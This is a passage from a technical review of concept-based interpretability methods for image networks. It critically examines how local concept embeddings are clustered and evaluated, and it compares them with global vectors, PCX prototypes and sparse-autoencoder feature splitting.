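The user then chooses where to cut the tree. For a single concept, Mikriukov and colleagues set a threshold on the merging cost by hand. The average of the LoCEs in each resulting cluster is a sub-global LoCE, or SGloCE. In the table above, the clusters for near and distant cars would have the SGloCEs (1, −2) and (−2, 1), and each would detect its own kind of car in new images. The tree does not determine how many variants there are, because Ward's method builds a tree for any set of vectors, even a single round cloud, and lowering the threshold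 never reduces the number of clusters.

When there are several concepts, an automatic rule based on purity decides where to cut the tree. A cluster's purity is the share of its vectors that belong to its most common concept. The rule starts from the cluster that contains all the vectors and moves down the tree. It keeps a cluster if its purity is above 0.8 or if it holds fewer than 5% of all vectors. Otherwise, it splits the cluster into the two that were merged to form it. The following example applies the rule to an invented set of 100 bus and 100 truck vectors, where 5% is 10 vectors.

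| Cluster | Bus | Truck | Purity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | Split into A and B |
| A | 76 | 4 | 0.95 | Keep |
| B | 24 | 96 | 0.80 | Split into B1 and B2 |
| B1 | 19 | 93 | 0.83 | Keep |
| B2 | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | Keep, because it is small |

The purity of the whole clustering is the average of the kept clusters' purities, weighted by size:

Purity = (1/|V|) Σ_Q max_C |Q ∩ V_C|

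V is the set of all vectors, V_C is the subset for concept C, and the sum runs over the kept clusters Q. In the example, purity is (76 + 93 + 5)/200 = 0.87. Low purity suggests that the network represents different concepts similarly, and Mikriukov and colleagues use purity to measure concept confusion.

Purity can only stay the same or rise when a cluster splits, and it reaches 1 if every vector has its own cluster, so Mikriukov and colleagues also report the number of clusters. Purity also depends on the number of concepts. If all vectors were in one cluster, it would be 0.5 for two equally common concepts and 0.05 for twenty. The rule stops splitting a cluster once it is pure enough. If near and distant cars form neighbouring groups with no other concept between them, the rule keeps them as one "car" cluster, so variants of a concept are easier to find by clustering that concept's vectors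 alone.

Ward's method compares vectors by ordinary distance, which depends on length as well as direction. The vectors (1, −2) and (10, −20) predict the same mask but are about 20 units apart, much further than (1, −2) is from (−2, 1). When a fit separates concept and background perfectly, making the vector longer keeps lowering the loss, so the length depends partly on when the optimiser stops. Some clusters could therefore reflect how quickly the fit progressed rather than which channels matter. *GCPV* advises against scaling the vectors to equal length, saying that this distorts the intensity of the filters. The later version suggests that comparing vectors by angle, which ignores length, may also work well.

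### A map in two dimensions

The second procedure produces a two-dimensional map of the LoCEs. It uses UMAP to reduce each LoCE to two numbers while keeping neighbours close together as far as possible. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the map. Each Gaussian is an oval cloud that is densest at the centre. Researchers can fit the mixture to one concept or to all concepts together.

The number of Gaussians, between 1 and 40, comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises parameters:

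BIC = m · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here n is the number of points, m is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the points under the mixture. The best mixture has the lowest BIC. Each extra Gaussian on a plane adds six parameters: two for its centre, three for its shape and one for its share of the points. With 500 vectors, an extra Gaussian therefore has to raise ln L by more than 3 × ln 500, or about 18.6, to lower the BIC.

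If the BIC selects three Gaussians for "car", the concept does not necessarily have three variants, because a single curved or lopsided group also takes several Gaussians to describe. UMAP also distorts the data. Mikriukov and colleagues choose it partly because they say it preserves local density, but UMAP adjusts its distances around each point to how close the neighbours are, which tends to even out dense and sparse areas. *GCPV* had ruled out reducing the dimensions because this might remove important information. The later version acknowledges that the reduction distorts the data but uses it to produce a picture people can read. The tree from Ward's method is better evidence for a group, since it uses all the weights.

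### When the fit fails

Mikriukov and colleagues tested the fitting procedure on 950 images from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object masks. They used 50 images for each of 19 concepts and several layers from each of six networks. They counted a fit as failed if its IoU was zero. With the recommended settings, the failure rate was below 10% for most layers and below 2% for many.

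Small objects are one cause of failure. When the method shrinks a mask to a coarse grid, a small object may disappear entirely, and then no vector can succeed. Failures were more common on a 50 × 50 grid than on a 100 × 100 grid. A 200 × 200 grid reduced them further but required four times as much computation, so Mikriukov and colleagues settled on 100 × 100.

Vanishing masks can explain only a few of the failures, though. An empty mask has an IoU of zero in every layer of every network, so there cannot be more empty masks than there are failures in the layer with the fewest. In one layer of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional classifier, only 0.3% of fits failed at 50 × 50 and 0.1% at 100 × 100. If all the networks saw the same 950 images, at most about three masks were empty at 50 × 50 and about one at 100 × 100.

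Other causes are labelling errors, concepts with an unusual appearance, activations that no linear rule can separate, and an optimiser that gets stuck. Successful fits can also have bad labels. Mikriukov and colleagues add up the distances from each LoCE to all others of the same concept and inspect the images with the largest totals. For capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training, one of these images had a mask in which the annotator had drawn the animal's outline but not filled it in. For people, one was a close-up that showed only a hand.

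The worst results came from SWIN, a transformer that processes an image in small windows and merges them from layer to layer. In the first SWIN layer tested, 96.7% of fits failed. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that different parts of an object are in different windows at this stage, so no single set of weights can find all of them. But some of these failures are due to the fitting procedure. The table below gives SWIN's failure rates when only the resolution of the comparison changes.

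| Resolution | First layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 99.4% | 56.8% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 17.3% |
| 100 × 100 | 96.7% | 24.9% | 47.6% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| 200 × 200 | 71.7% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Every row uses the same network and activations. In the third layer, almost half of the fits failed at 100 × 100, but fewer than one in twelve failed at 200 × 200. Missing information in the layer therefore cannot explain most of the failures at the lower resolution.

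A successful LoCE is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its IoU is measured on the same image it was fitted to. With 768 weights for only 196 patches, a LoCE from the vision transformer could in principle fit almost any mask, even a random one, although Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to be at much risk of overfitting. A control task would therefore be useful here too. LoCEs from the transformer's last layer averaged an IoU of only 0.52 on MS COCO, so the coarse grid and the short, non-convex optimisation must limit the fit considerably.

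### Noise and computing cost

A method that compares vectors from different images needs vectors that don't change much for trivial reasons. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the 950 images, kept the masks unchanged, and fitted new LoCEs. They compared each new vector with the original by subtracting the mean from both and computing their cosine similarity.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested 17 layers with two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel. When its standard deviation was 1% of the brightness range, the similarity was at least 0.91 in all but one layer. At 10%, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The other kind of noise turned random pixels black or white. When this affected 1% of the pixels, the similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 and was below 0.6 in seven layers. The similarity was mostly higher in earlier layers than in later ones, which they attribute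 to noise building up as it passes through the network.

They conclude that LoCEs are robust even to large amounts of noise. This is fair for faint noise but seems generous for the stronger kinds, since a similarity of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. Whether that is small depends on how similar the LoCEs of two different car images usually are. If their similarity is also around 0.6, the noise changes a vector as much as a change of image does. The measure also ignores the length of the vectors, which affects Ward's clustering.

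Fitting LoCEs takes about as much computation as fitting one global vector to the same images for the same number of rounds. The work grows with the number of images, the number of rounds and the size of the activation map. For the vision transformer, computing the scores for one image 50 times takes about 7.5 million multiplications, far fewer than running the image through the network once.

Clustering is the bottleneck because it compares every pair of vectors. The 3,212 MS COCO masks in Mikriukov and colleagues' main experiments give about 5.2 million pairs, and ten times as many masks would give more than 500 million. The UMAP procedure scales better.

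### A cloud of classifier weights

A car's LoCE is a set of classifier weights that separate the car from the rest of the image. These weights depend on the background as much as on the car, so a plot of LoCEs doesn't show where the network puts car activations in latent space.

Two images could contain cars with identical activations, at (2, 2), but different backgrounds. In the first image, the background is at (2, 0), and the vector (−1, 2) separates it from the car, with scores of −2 for the background and 2 for the car. In the second, the background is at (0, 2), and the vector (2, −1) gives the same scores. The two LoCEs point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. A set of such images would give two clear clusters of LoCEs, even though every car has the same activations.

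The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the car a score of 2 and both backgrounds a score of 1. All the scores are positive, so the GloCE marks everything as car. A linear rule with a constant term could separate car from background in both images by requiring the two channels to add up to more than 3. The concept is completely uniform here, and the failure comes from the backgrounds and the missing constant.

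Conversely, cars in different parts of latent space can share a LoCE if they differ from their backgrounds in the same way. For example, the vector (1, −2) separates a car at (2, 0) from a background at (1, 1), with scores of 2 and −1. It also separates a car at (4, 1) from a background at (3, 2), with the same scores.

A cluster of LoCEs is thus evidence that a group of images has similar contrasts between the concept and its surroundings. The cars in those images may also be similar, but one cannot tell this from the LoCEs alone. One could check this by averaging the activation pixels inside each mask and clustering the averages, without a classifier, though the averages would still contain some context from around the object.

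Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and regard it as useful. They argue that networks represent concepts partly through other concepts, and that the scene determines which of these matter. For a cat on a sofa, the network may need features that distinguish fluffy things from sofas. If a dog lies next to the cat, fluffiness no longer helps and the network needs features that distinguish cats from dogs. A global vector hides these differences between scenes because it has to separate cats from every background in the data set, including ones that never occur with a particular cat.

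Someone debugging a network often needs to explain its output on a single image, such as why a detector missed a particular cat on a sofa. LoCEs can also be used to search for similar scenes. When the search started from a cat next to a monitor, the nearest vectors mostly came from other cats near monitors or laptops. Such searches can reveal where similarity in the latent space differs from human judgment, as when a search starting from people playing baseball also returned skiers.

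These are good reasons to use LoCEs to study scenes, but they make the vectors harder to use as evidence about the shape of a concept in latent space. For future work, Mikriukov and colleagues propose placing the same object on many random backgrounds before fitting its vector.

Some of the grouping also appears without any learning. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026) fitted LoCEs to street scenes for five concepts: road, building, vegetation, car and person. They used one untrained network with random weights and three trained on unlabelled images in different ways. For each network, they divided the average distance between concepts by the average distance within a concept.

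| Network | Distance between concepts ÷ distance within | Clustering error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.52 | 0.51 |
| Trained to locate image patches | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| Trained to match altered copies of an image | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Trained to remove noise | 5.35 | 0 |

Training clearly improved the clustering, and the network trained to remove noise separated the concepts perfectly. But by the distance measure, two of the trained networks were only slightly better than the untrained one. Roads are usually grey and at the bottom of a street scene, and trees are green, so even random filters are likely to respond to them differently. A cluster of LoCEs therefore has to be compared with what an untrained network produces before it counts as evidence of something the network learned.

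## Evidence that concepts split into sub-concepts

Mikriukov and colleagues found that the LoCEs from car images formed at least two groups in each of the six networks they tested, and the groups seemed to correspond to near and distant cars. The LoCEs would have formed one group if a network represented all cars in much the same way against similar backgrounds. In their comparison, however, several vectors segmented a concept only slightly better than one.

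### Six networks and three data sets

Four of the networks are classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are small convolutional networks, while ViT (the base vision transformer) and SWIN are transformers. The other two, YOLOv5 and DETR, are detectors, which also locate each object they find. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object, and the detectors on the more crowded scenes of MS COCO.

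| Data set | Concepts | Images | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, validation part | 19 | 2,382 | 3,212 |
| PASCAL VOC, validation part | 20 | 1,449 | 2,147 |
| Capybaras | 1 | 165 | 165 |

Most of the results come from MS COCO, with 500 masks of people, 1,622 of eight kinds of vehicle and 1,090 of ten kinds of animal. Mikriukov and colleagues examined a middle layer, a deep layer and the last layer before the output of each network. They left out SWIN's middle layer because its early layers gave poor fits, which left 17 combinations of network and layer.

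None of the networks had seen capybaras in training, but LoCEs fitted them better than the familiar concepts. In DETR's deep layer, the average IoU was 0.86 for capybaras, 0.74 for PASCAL VOC and 0.68 for MS COCO. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the capybara photographs, which are mostly simple close-ups. A high LoCE score therefore shows only that the layer has some features that distinguish the object from its background in that photograph, not that the network has learned the concept.

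### Near cars, distant cars and people on skis

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for variants of "car" by clustering only the car LoCEs, cutting the resulting tree at a hand-chosen threshold, and averaging each cluster into an SGloCE. They found near, middle-distance and distant cars in both detectors, but only near and middle-distance cars in all four classifiers.

They suggest two reasons for the difference: ImageNet photographs rarely show small, distant objects, and the deeper layers of classifiers typically have a coarse grid. But they searched the deep layer of each detector and the last layer of each classifier, so the missing group could also be an effect of depth. The grid explanation doesn't work well for ViT, which has the same 14 × 14 grid in every layer. Searching the classifiers' deep layers too would help to identify the cause.

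The LoCEs of people grouped by distance from the camera, pose, activity, clothing and background. Small clusters contained people playing tennis, playing baseball, skiing and surfing. Each of these activities has a typical background, such as snow or water. Since a LoCE depends on the background as much as on the object, these clusters could form even if the network represented all the people identically. The car groups are harder to explain this way, because near and distant cars both appear on roads.

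Mikriukov and colleagues use example images as evidence for the car groups. They don't measure how far away the cars are or check whether the same groups appear in a different sample of images.

### Distance or mask size

A distant car also has a small mask, and mask size alone could produce the groups. In ViT, each activation pixel corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 image pixels. A car 112 pixels wide and high can fill 49 patches, but a car 12 pixels across fills only part of a patch, so its activation pixel represents a mixture of car and road. The LoCE for the small car has to separate this mixture from the rest of the image, which may require different weights even if the network uses the same features for cars at any distance.

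People also grouped by distance, which fits this explanation but would fit equally well if the networks processed small and large objects differently in general. YOLOv5 does this by design, since it has separate output branches for objects of different sizes. If size explains the grouping, "distant car" might belong to a broader category of small objects, and calling it a variant of "car" would be misleading.

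Clustering small cars, large cars and small boats together would test whether size matters more than the concept. If it does, the small cars should group with the small boats. Size doesn't override everything, because vehicles and animals occupied different regions when Mikriukov and colleagues mapped all the concepts together, but it could still divide the cars. Another check would be to cluster near and distant cars in an untrained network, which Paulke and colleagues used as a baseline for whole concepts. If the cars formed separate groups there too, training would not be the cause of the split.

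### Counting the groups

The number of groups is less informative than which cars are in them. At a low enough threshold, the classifiers' cars would also have split into three groups, and we would then need to check whether the third group contained distant cars.

The car groups come from the tree, so UMAP cannot have created them. But Mikriukov and colleagues also cite their two-dimensional maps, where many concepts needed several Gaussians. They take this as a sign of sub-concepts.

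This is weak evidence because the BIC can favor two Gaussians even when the points form one continuous group. Suppose 500 points, as many as there are LoCEs for people, lie evenly along a straight strip. One Gaussian fits them poorly because its density is highest in the middle. Replacing it with two equal Gaussians, one for each half of the strip, raises the log-likelihood by about 34. The BIC favors the second Gaussian if the gain is more than 18.6, so the strip would be split into two groups.

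### Rare variants in random samples

Mikriukov and colleagues argue that training sets of only 50 to 100 images average out the smaller sub-concepts. In their appendix, they support this with the earlier calculation for a variant that appears in 10 of 100 images, without training any vectors to test it. They add that a random sample of 10 of those images has only about a one in 1.2 million chance of including at least seven that show the variant.

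The result doesn't apply to common variants. If half of the 100 images showed distant cars, about 16% of random samples of 10 would contain at least seven such images, so training vectors on many random samples of this size might reveal the variant.

The calculation also does not show how much worse a vector performs when it is trained on a mixture of variants, because the vector may still detect every variant through a feature they share.

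### How much a single vector loses

The segmentation scores in the table are more direct evidence. They are the average IoU on MS COCO for five ways of representing a concept. "Global" is one vector trained on all the images, which Mikriukov and colleagues call Net2Vec. "Single filter" is their version of Network Dissection.

| Network and layer | LoCE | SGloCE | Global | GloCE | Single filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
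| YOLOv5, middle | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| YOLOv5, deep | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv5, last | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3, middle | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV3, deep | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| MobileNetV3, last | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet, middle | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet, deep | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
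| EfficientNet, last | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| DETR, middle | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| DETR, deep | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DETR, last | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ViT, middle | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| ViT, deep | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| ViT, last | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SWIN, deep | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
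| SWIN, last | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The SGloCEs beat the global vector in 13 of the 17 cases and lose in the other four. As Mikriukov and colleagues say, the advantage is slight, at 0.03 on average. They also call it consistent, but it is not, because the global vector is better by 0.05 to 0.10 in the last layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN.

The global vector, which is trained on all the images, has a higher IoU than the GloCE in every case, by 0.16 on average. Both are single vectors for the whole concept, so the number of vectors cannot explain the difference. Replacing the GloCE's overall average with several cluster averages raises the IoU by 0.19, only 0.03 more than the global vector does. Most of the GloCE's shortfall is therefore due to averaging.

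SWIN's last layer is an extreme example, where the GloCE for people has an IoU of 0.01 and the global vector has 0.57. A good single vector for people therefore exists in this layer, but averaging their LoCEs doesn't produce it.

### Choosing the best cluster

Even the SGloCEs' average advantage of 0.03 may be inflated. Mikriukov and colleagues report the score of the "best matching" SGloCE but don't explain how they match it to an image or a concept. They may have tried each SGloCE on an image and kept the highest IoU, or used the SGloCE of the cluster that contains the image's own LoCE. Both methods use the true mask to choose the SGloCE, the second indirectly, because the LoCE was fitted to that mask. They might instead have chosen one SGloCE per concept by its average score, which would inflate the advantage less.

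Suppose one vector scores 0.6 on one image and 0.4 on another, and a second vector scores the reverse. Each averages 0.5, but picking the better one for each image gives an average of 0.6. Someone using the vectors on a new photograph wouldn't know which to pick, a problem that doesn't arise with the single global vector.

The gap between the SGloCEs and the GloCE is probably due partly to differences between the clusters that affect segmentation, not just to having several SGloCEs to choose from. If the clusters were large random groups of LoCEs, their averages would all be close to the GloCE, and choosing among them would gain little. The clusters may correspond to variants of a concept, but differences between backgrounds could have the same effect.

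The comparison also seems to lack separate test images, because it covers all 3,212 masks, the same number used to compute the LoCEs. A fairer test would train one vector for each cluster, choose among them without using the mask, and score the result on new images.

### Layers where one vector is enough

The LoCE column shows how well each vector fits its own image. Mikriukov and colleagues treat it as the highest score that the averaged vectors could reach. In the last layers of EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, the global vector comes within 0.01 of it. For animals, the global vector is better than the LoCEs in all three layers:

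| Last layer | LoCE, animals | Global vector, animals |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SWIN | 0.62 | 0.66 |

This should rarely happen if each LoCE were the best vector for its image, since the fitting procedure could have found the global vector. The loss and IoU could disagree slightly, but incomplete optimisation is a more likely cause. In tests of the fitting procedure, about a tenth of the fits in ViT's last layer failed outright. The LoCE scores are therefore not an upper limit, and a better optimiser might reveal a larger gap.

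Still, a single vector does about as well in these layers as 3,212 vectors each fitted to its own image. This is good evidence that one vector is enough for segmentation there, at least at the quality these fits achieve. Mikriukov and colleagues found separate groups of near and middle-distance cars in the same layers, yet for vehicles, which include the cars, the global vector is only 0.03 to 0.06 behind the LoCEs. The groups can therefore exist without making a single vector much worse.

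The gap between LoCEs and the global vector is larger in earlier layers. In the five networks with a middle layer in the table, it averages 0.27 in the middle layer and 0.08 in the last. Mikriukov and colleagues expect something like this, because shallow layers may not yet have merged the variants of a concept. But the gap also shrinks because the LoCEs get worse. In ViT, the global vector improves from 0.42 to 0.52 between the two layers, while the LoCEs fall from 0.66 to 0.52. Merging variants should help the global vector, but it doesn't explain why vectors fitted to single images get worse.

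The SGloCEs have their largest advantage over the global vector, 0.16, in SWIN's deep layer. For people, they score 0.51 and the global vector scores 0.23. The concept of people may have several variants in this layer, or the optimiser may have failed to find a good global vector. Repeating the global fit from several starting points would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Prototypes of predictions

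Another way to find variants is to group images by what the network relied on to classify them. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues introduce Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. PCX groups images this way for one output class at a time and needs no masks.

PCX treats each filter or neuron in a layer as one concept. For each training image of a class, it estimates how much each concept contributed to the class's output score. It preferably does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network. These estimates form the image's relevance vector. PCX then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the class's relevance vectors, and the mean of each Gaussian is a prototype.

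For a new image with relevance vector ν, PCX finds the most likely prototype μ and computes the difference ν − μ. In one example, the most likely prototype for a flamingo photograph represents flamingos standing in water. Water has a relevance of 4.3% in the photograph and 2.3% in the prototype, while red has 1.3% and 4.3%. The network therefore relied more on water and less on the bird's colour than is typical for such images.

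PCX groups predictions by how the network reaches them, so the groups need not be variants of the object. Flamingos in water may be the same kind of flamingo as those on land. Other prototypes corresponded to different types of hen, which is closer to a sub-concept. Some prototypes came from ambiguous or wrong labels. The ImageNet class "tiger cat" had a prototype for tigers, and "passenger car", which means a railway carriage, had one for buses. Clusters can therefore reflect a label that covers several different things, even if the network represents each of them simply.

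Dreyer and colleagues tested their prototypes with a method that would also be useful for LoCEs. They pooled eight related animal classes, computed eight prototypes, and measured how often new images were assigned to the correct one. Accuracy was 56% to 71% with relevance vectors, depending on the network, and 25% to 42% with vectors of plain activations, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. The advantage of relevance vectors may be smaller for variants within a class, because relevance vectors for different classes explain different outputs and may differ partly for that reason.

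They also checked whether the prototypes were stable by computing five prototypes on different subsets of the data and comparing the matched pairs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.96 for relevance vectors and between 0.93 and 0.99 for activations. Activations mostly scored higher even though they were much worse at identifying the animal classes, so stability alone doesn't show that the groups are meaningful. Averages of activations may look alike because they share a large common part.

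As with the tree of LoCEs, the user chooses the number of groups. Using more prototypes made the assignment of new images more accurate but the prototypes less stable. It did not significantly improve faithfulness, which Dreyer and colleagues measured by switching off the concepts most important to the nearest prototype and recording how far the class score fell. A finer division of a class therefore describes its images in more detail, but it was not clearly better at identifying what the network relied on.

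### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find concepts in language models without labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs each activation vector from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers train an autoencoder with more features, one broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, a broad feature stops responding to some of its examples because a narrower feature responds to them instead. For example, a "car" feature might respond to every car except taxis, which activate a separate "taxi" feature.

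In a ReLU autoencoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, and a group of features picks out the region where all of them are active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite group of features can separate a concept from everything else only if the concept's convex hull contains no other examples or limit points of them. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the concept's points and every line segment between them.

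This applies to the earlier example, with near cars at (2, 0), distant cars at (0, 2) and background at (1, 1). Splitting here reflects a real gap between the two kinds of car, because the background lies on the line between them. No group of ReLU features can therefore pick out exactly the cars, but two separate features can each pick out one kind, for example if one responds when the first channel exceeds 1.5 and the other when the second channel does.

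Splitting does not work in every case. Zhang and colleagues point to hierarchies, where a feature has to separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one. If some ordinary cars lie between different kinds of taxi, no group of ReLU features can pick out exactly the taxis. The proofs also concern what an autoencoder could represent with freely chosen weights, which training may not produce.

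Absorption, on the other hand, can occur even when all the variants share a direction. Suppose an ordinary car has the activation vector (1, 0) and a taxi has (1, 1), so that the first channel stands for "car" and the second for "taxi". A ReLU autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty λ times the total strength of the active features. If each feature adds a direction of length 1 to the reconstruction, there are two ways to rebuild a taxi perfectly:

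- A "car" feature and a "taxi" feature are both active with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ.
- One feature pointing along (1, 1) is active with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

The second way incurs a smaller penalty on active features, so training favours it. The "car" feature can then use the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for an ordinary car and 0 for a taxi, leaving it inactive for taxis. Yet a linear probe with weights (1, 0) would give both vehicles a score of 1 and detect every car. The autoencoder appears to show two separate kinds of car only because of the penalty.

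Whether a concept splits also depends on the type of autoencoder. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the k features with the highest scores can be active. Zhang and colleagues note that a feature's active region can then consist of several pieces. With k = 2, the three earlier points no longer require separate features for near and distant cars. Suppose feature A always scores 1, feature B scores the first channel plus 0.5, and feature C scores the second channel plus 0.5.

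| Activation pixel | A | B | C | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car (2, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | A and B |
| Distant car (0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | A and C |
| Background (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | B and C |

Feature A is active for both kinds of car and inactive for the background. A ReLU autoencoder would need two features to cover the same activations. The number of features for a concept therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, so finding two features for "car" is not enough to show that the network itself distinguishes two kinds of car.

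## Evidence that concepts overlap

Mikriukov and colleagues examined how often different concepts occupy the same part of latent space, where no boundary can separate them. They pooled the LoCEs of all their concepts and measured how close vectors from different concepts lie to each other. They found overlap in all six networks. Some of it comes from the labels and photographs rather than the networks, and this overlap affects some of their measures much more than others.

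### Measuring overlap on six points

One measure is purity, the share of vectors that match the most common concept in their cluster. The other three use the distances between LoCEs directly.

Separation compares the gap between concepts with the spread within one:

Separation(C) = (smallest distance from a LoCE of C to a LoCE of any other concept) / (average distance between two LoCEs of C)

For a single pair of concepts, a second version divides the smallest distance between them by the largest distance between any two of their LoCEs.

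The overlap ratio of concept A with concept B is the share of A's LoCEs that are closer to some LoCE of B than to any other LoCE of A. It can differ from the overlap ratio of B with A.

Retrieval precision uses each LoCE as a search query. All other LoCEs are ranked by distance, and those among the k nearest that belong to the query's concept count as correct. Each correct result contributes the share of results up to that rank that are correct. The query's score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of relevant items. The mean score over all queries is the mean average precision, or mAP@k.

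Suppose that LoCEs had only one weight, with three buses at 0, 1 and 4 and three trucks at 6, 7 and 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of buses | Gap of 2 (from 4 to 6), average distance between buses (1 + 3 + 4)/3 = 2.67 | 0.75 |
| Separation of the pair | Gap of 2, largest distance 10 | 0.20 |
| Overlap ratio of buses with trucks | Only the bus at 4 has a truck as its nearest neighbour | 0.33 |
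| Overlap ratio of trucks with buses | Every truck has another truck as its nearest neighbour | 0 |
| Precision for the truck at 6, k = 3 | Results are truck, bus, truck, so (1 + 2/3)/2 | 0.83 |

Mikriukov and colleagues cannot have calculated mAP@k exactly as their printed formula defines it. Their data contain 500 LoCEs of people, so a query for a person has 499 relevant items, and five results could score at most 5/499, or about 0.01. Yet they report scores of up to 0.92 for people. They may have divided by k or by the number of correct results among the k. In the example, dividing by k would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.56. The scores are still useful for comparing layers, but because the divisor is uncertain, it is unclear what share of the neighbours was correct.

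### Mixed clusters and mixed neighbours

The table gives purity on both main data sets and retrieval precision on MS COCO. Each cell lists the values for the middle, deep and last layers, in that order.

| Network | Purity, MS COCO | Purity, PASCAL VOC | mAP@5, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 / 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.65 / 0.53 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
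| EfficientNet | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.28 / 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.61 |
| DETR | 0.40 / 0.48 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.68 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.73 / 0.39 |
| ViT | 0.25 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.56 |
| SWIN | – / 0.46 / 0.61 | – / 0.55 / 0.72 | – / 0.58 / 0.70 |

Even in SWIN's last layer, the best case on MS COCO, almost four in ten LoCEs were in a cluster where another concept was the most common. By both measures, concepts were best separated in the last layer of the classifiers and the deep layer of the detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues also report that more than 20% of LoCEs had a nearest neighbour from a different concept.

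The maximum possible purity depends on the number of clusters. If the 19 MS COCO concepts contribute equal numbers of vectors, no cluster can hold more than one concept's worth of matching vectors, so 17 clusters can't give a purity above 17/19, or 0.89. The clustering rule produced between 17.3 and 20.8 clusters on average for MS COCO, and between 24.4 and 27.9 for the 20 concepts of PASCAL VOC, where the maximum was therefore 1. Purity was higher on PASCAL VOC in 16 of the 17 layers. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to the simpler scenes and annotations, but some of the difference could come from having more clusters per concept. The limit on purity can't explain scores as low as 0.22, though.

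That lowest score comes from DETR's last layer, which is surprising because a single global vector per concept segmented better there than in the other two DETR layers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that DETR's later blocks specialise in particular detections instead of general features. Another explanation is that a LoCE only has to separate an object from the background of its own image. A vector that picks out any large object could do this for both buses and trucks, even if the layer distinguishes them along other directions. Training a probe to tell bus pixels from truck pixels would show whether the layer does distinguish them.

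People were easier to retrieve than animals or vehicles. In DETR's deep layer, mAP@5 was 0.92 for people, 0.71 for animals and 0.68 for vehicles. When the search covered 40 neighbours instead of five, the score fell to 0.51 for animals but only to 0.56 for vehicles. The animal concepts have on average 109 masks each and the vehicle concepts about 200, so a search for an animal runs out of close matches sooner.

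### Cars, trucks and buses

Mikriukov and colleagues computed the separation of each concept in one layer per network. The ranges below cover all six networks.

| Concept | Lowest separation | Highest separation |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Bus | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Person | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Capybara | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Zebra | 0.36 | 0.78 |

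In every network, pairwise separation was low among cars, trucks and buses, between buses and trains, and between cats and dogs. People would also call these pairs similar, and the objects in them often appear in similar surroundings.

Mikriukov and colleagues looked at the images in clusters that mixed cars, trucks and buses in DETR, EfficientNet and SWIN. Each cluster contained vehicles that looked alike, whatever their labels. They found that the labels were mixed for two reasons. In some images, annotators had outlined the same vehicle twice, with a different label each time, and the "truck" label also covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers. Car clusters and bus clusters were fairly distinct from each other, but both contained trucks.

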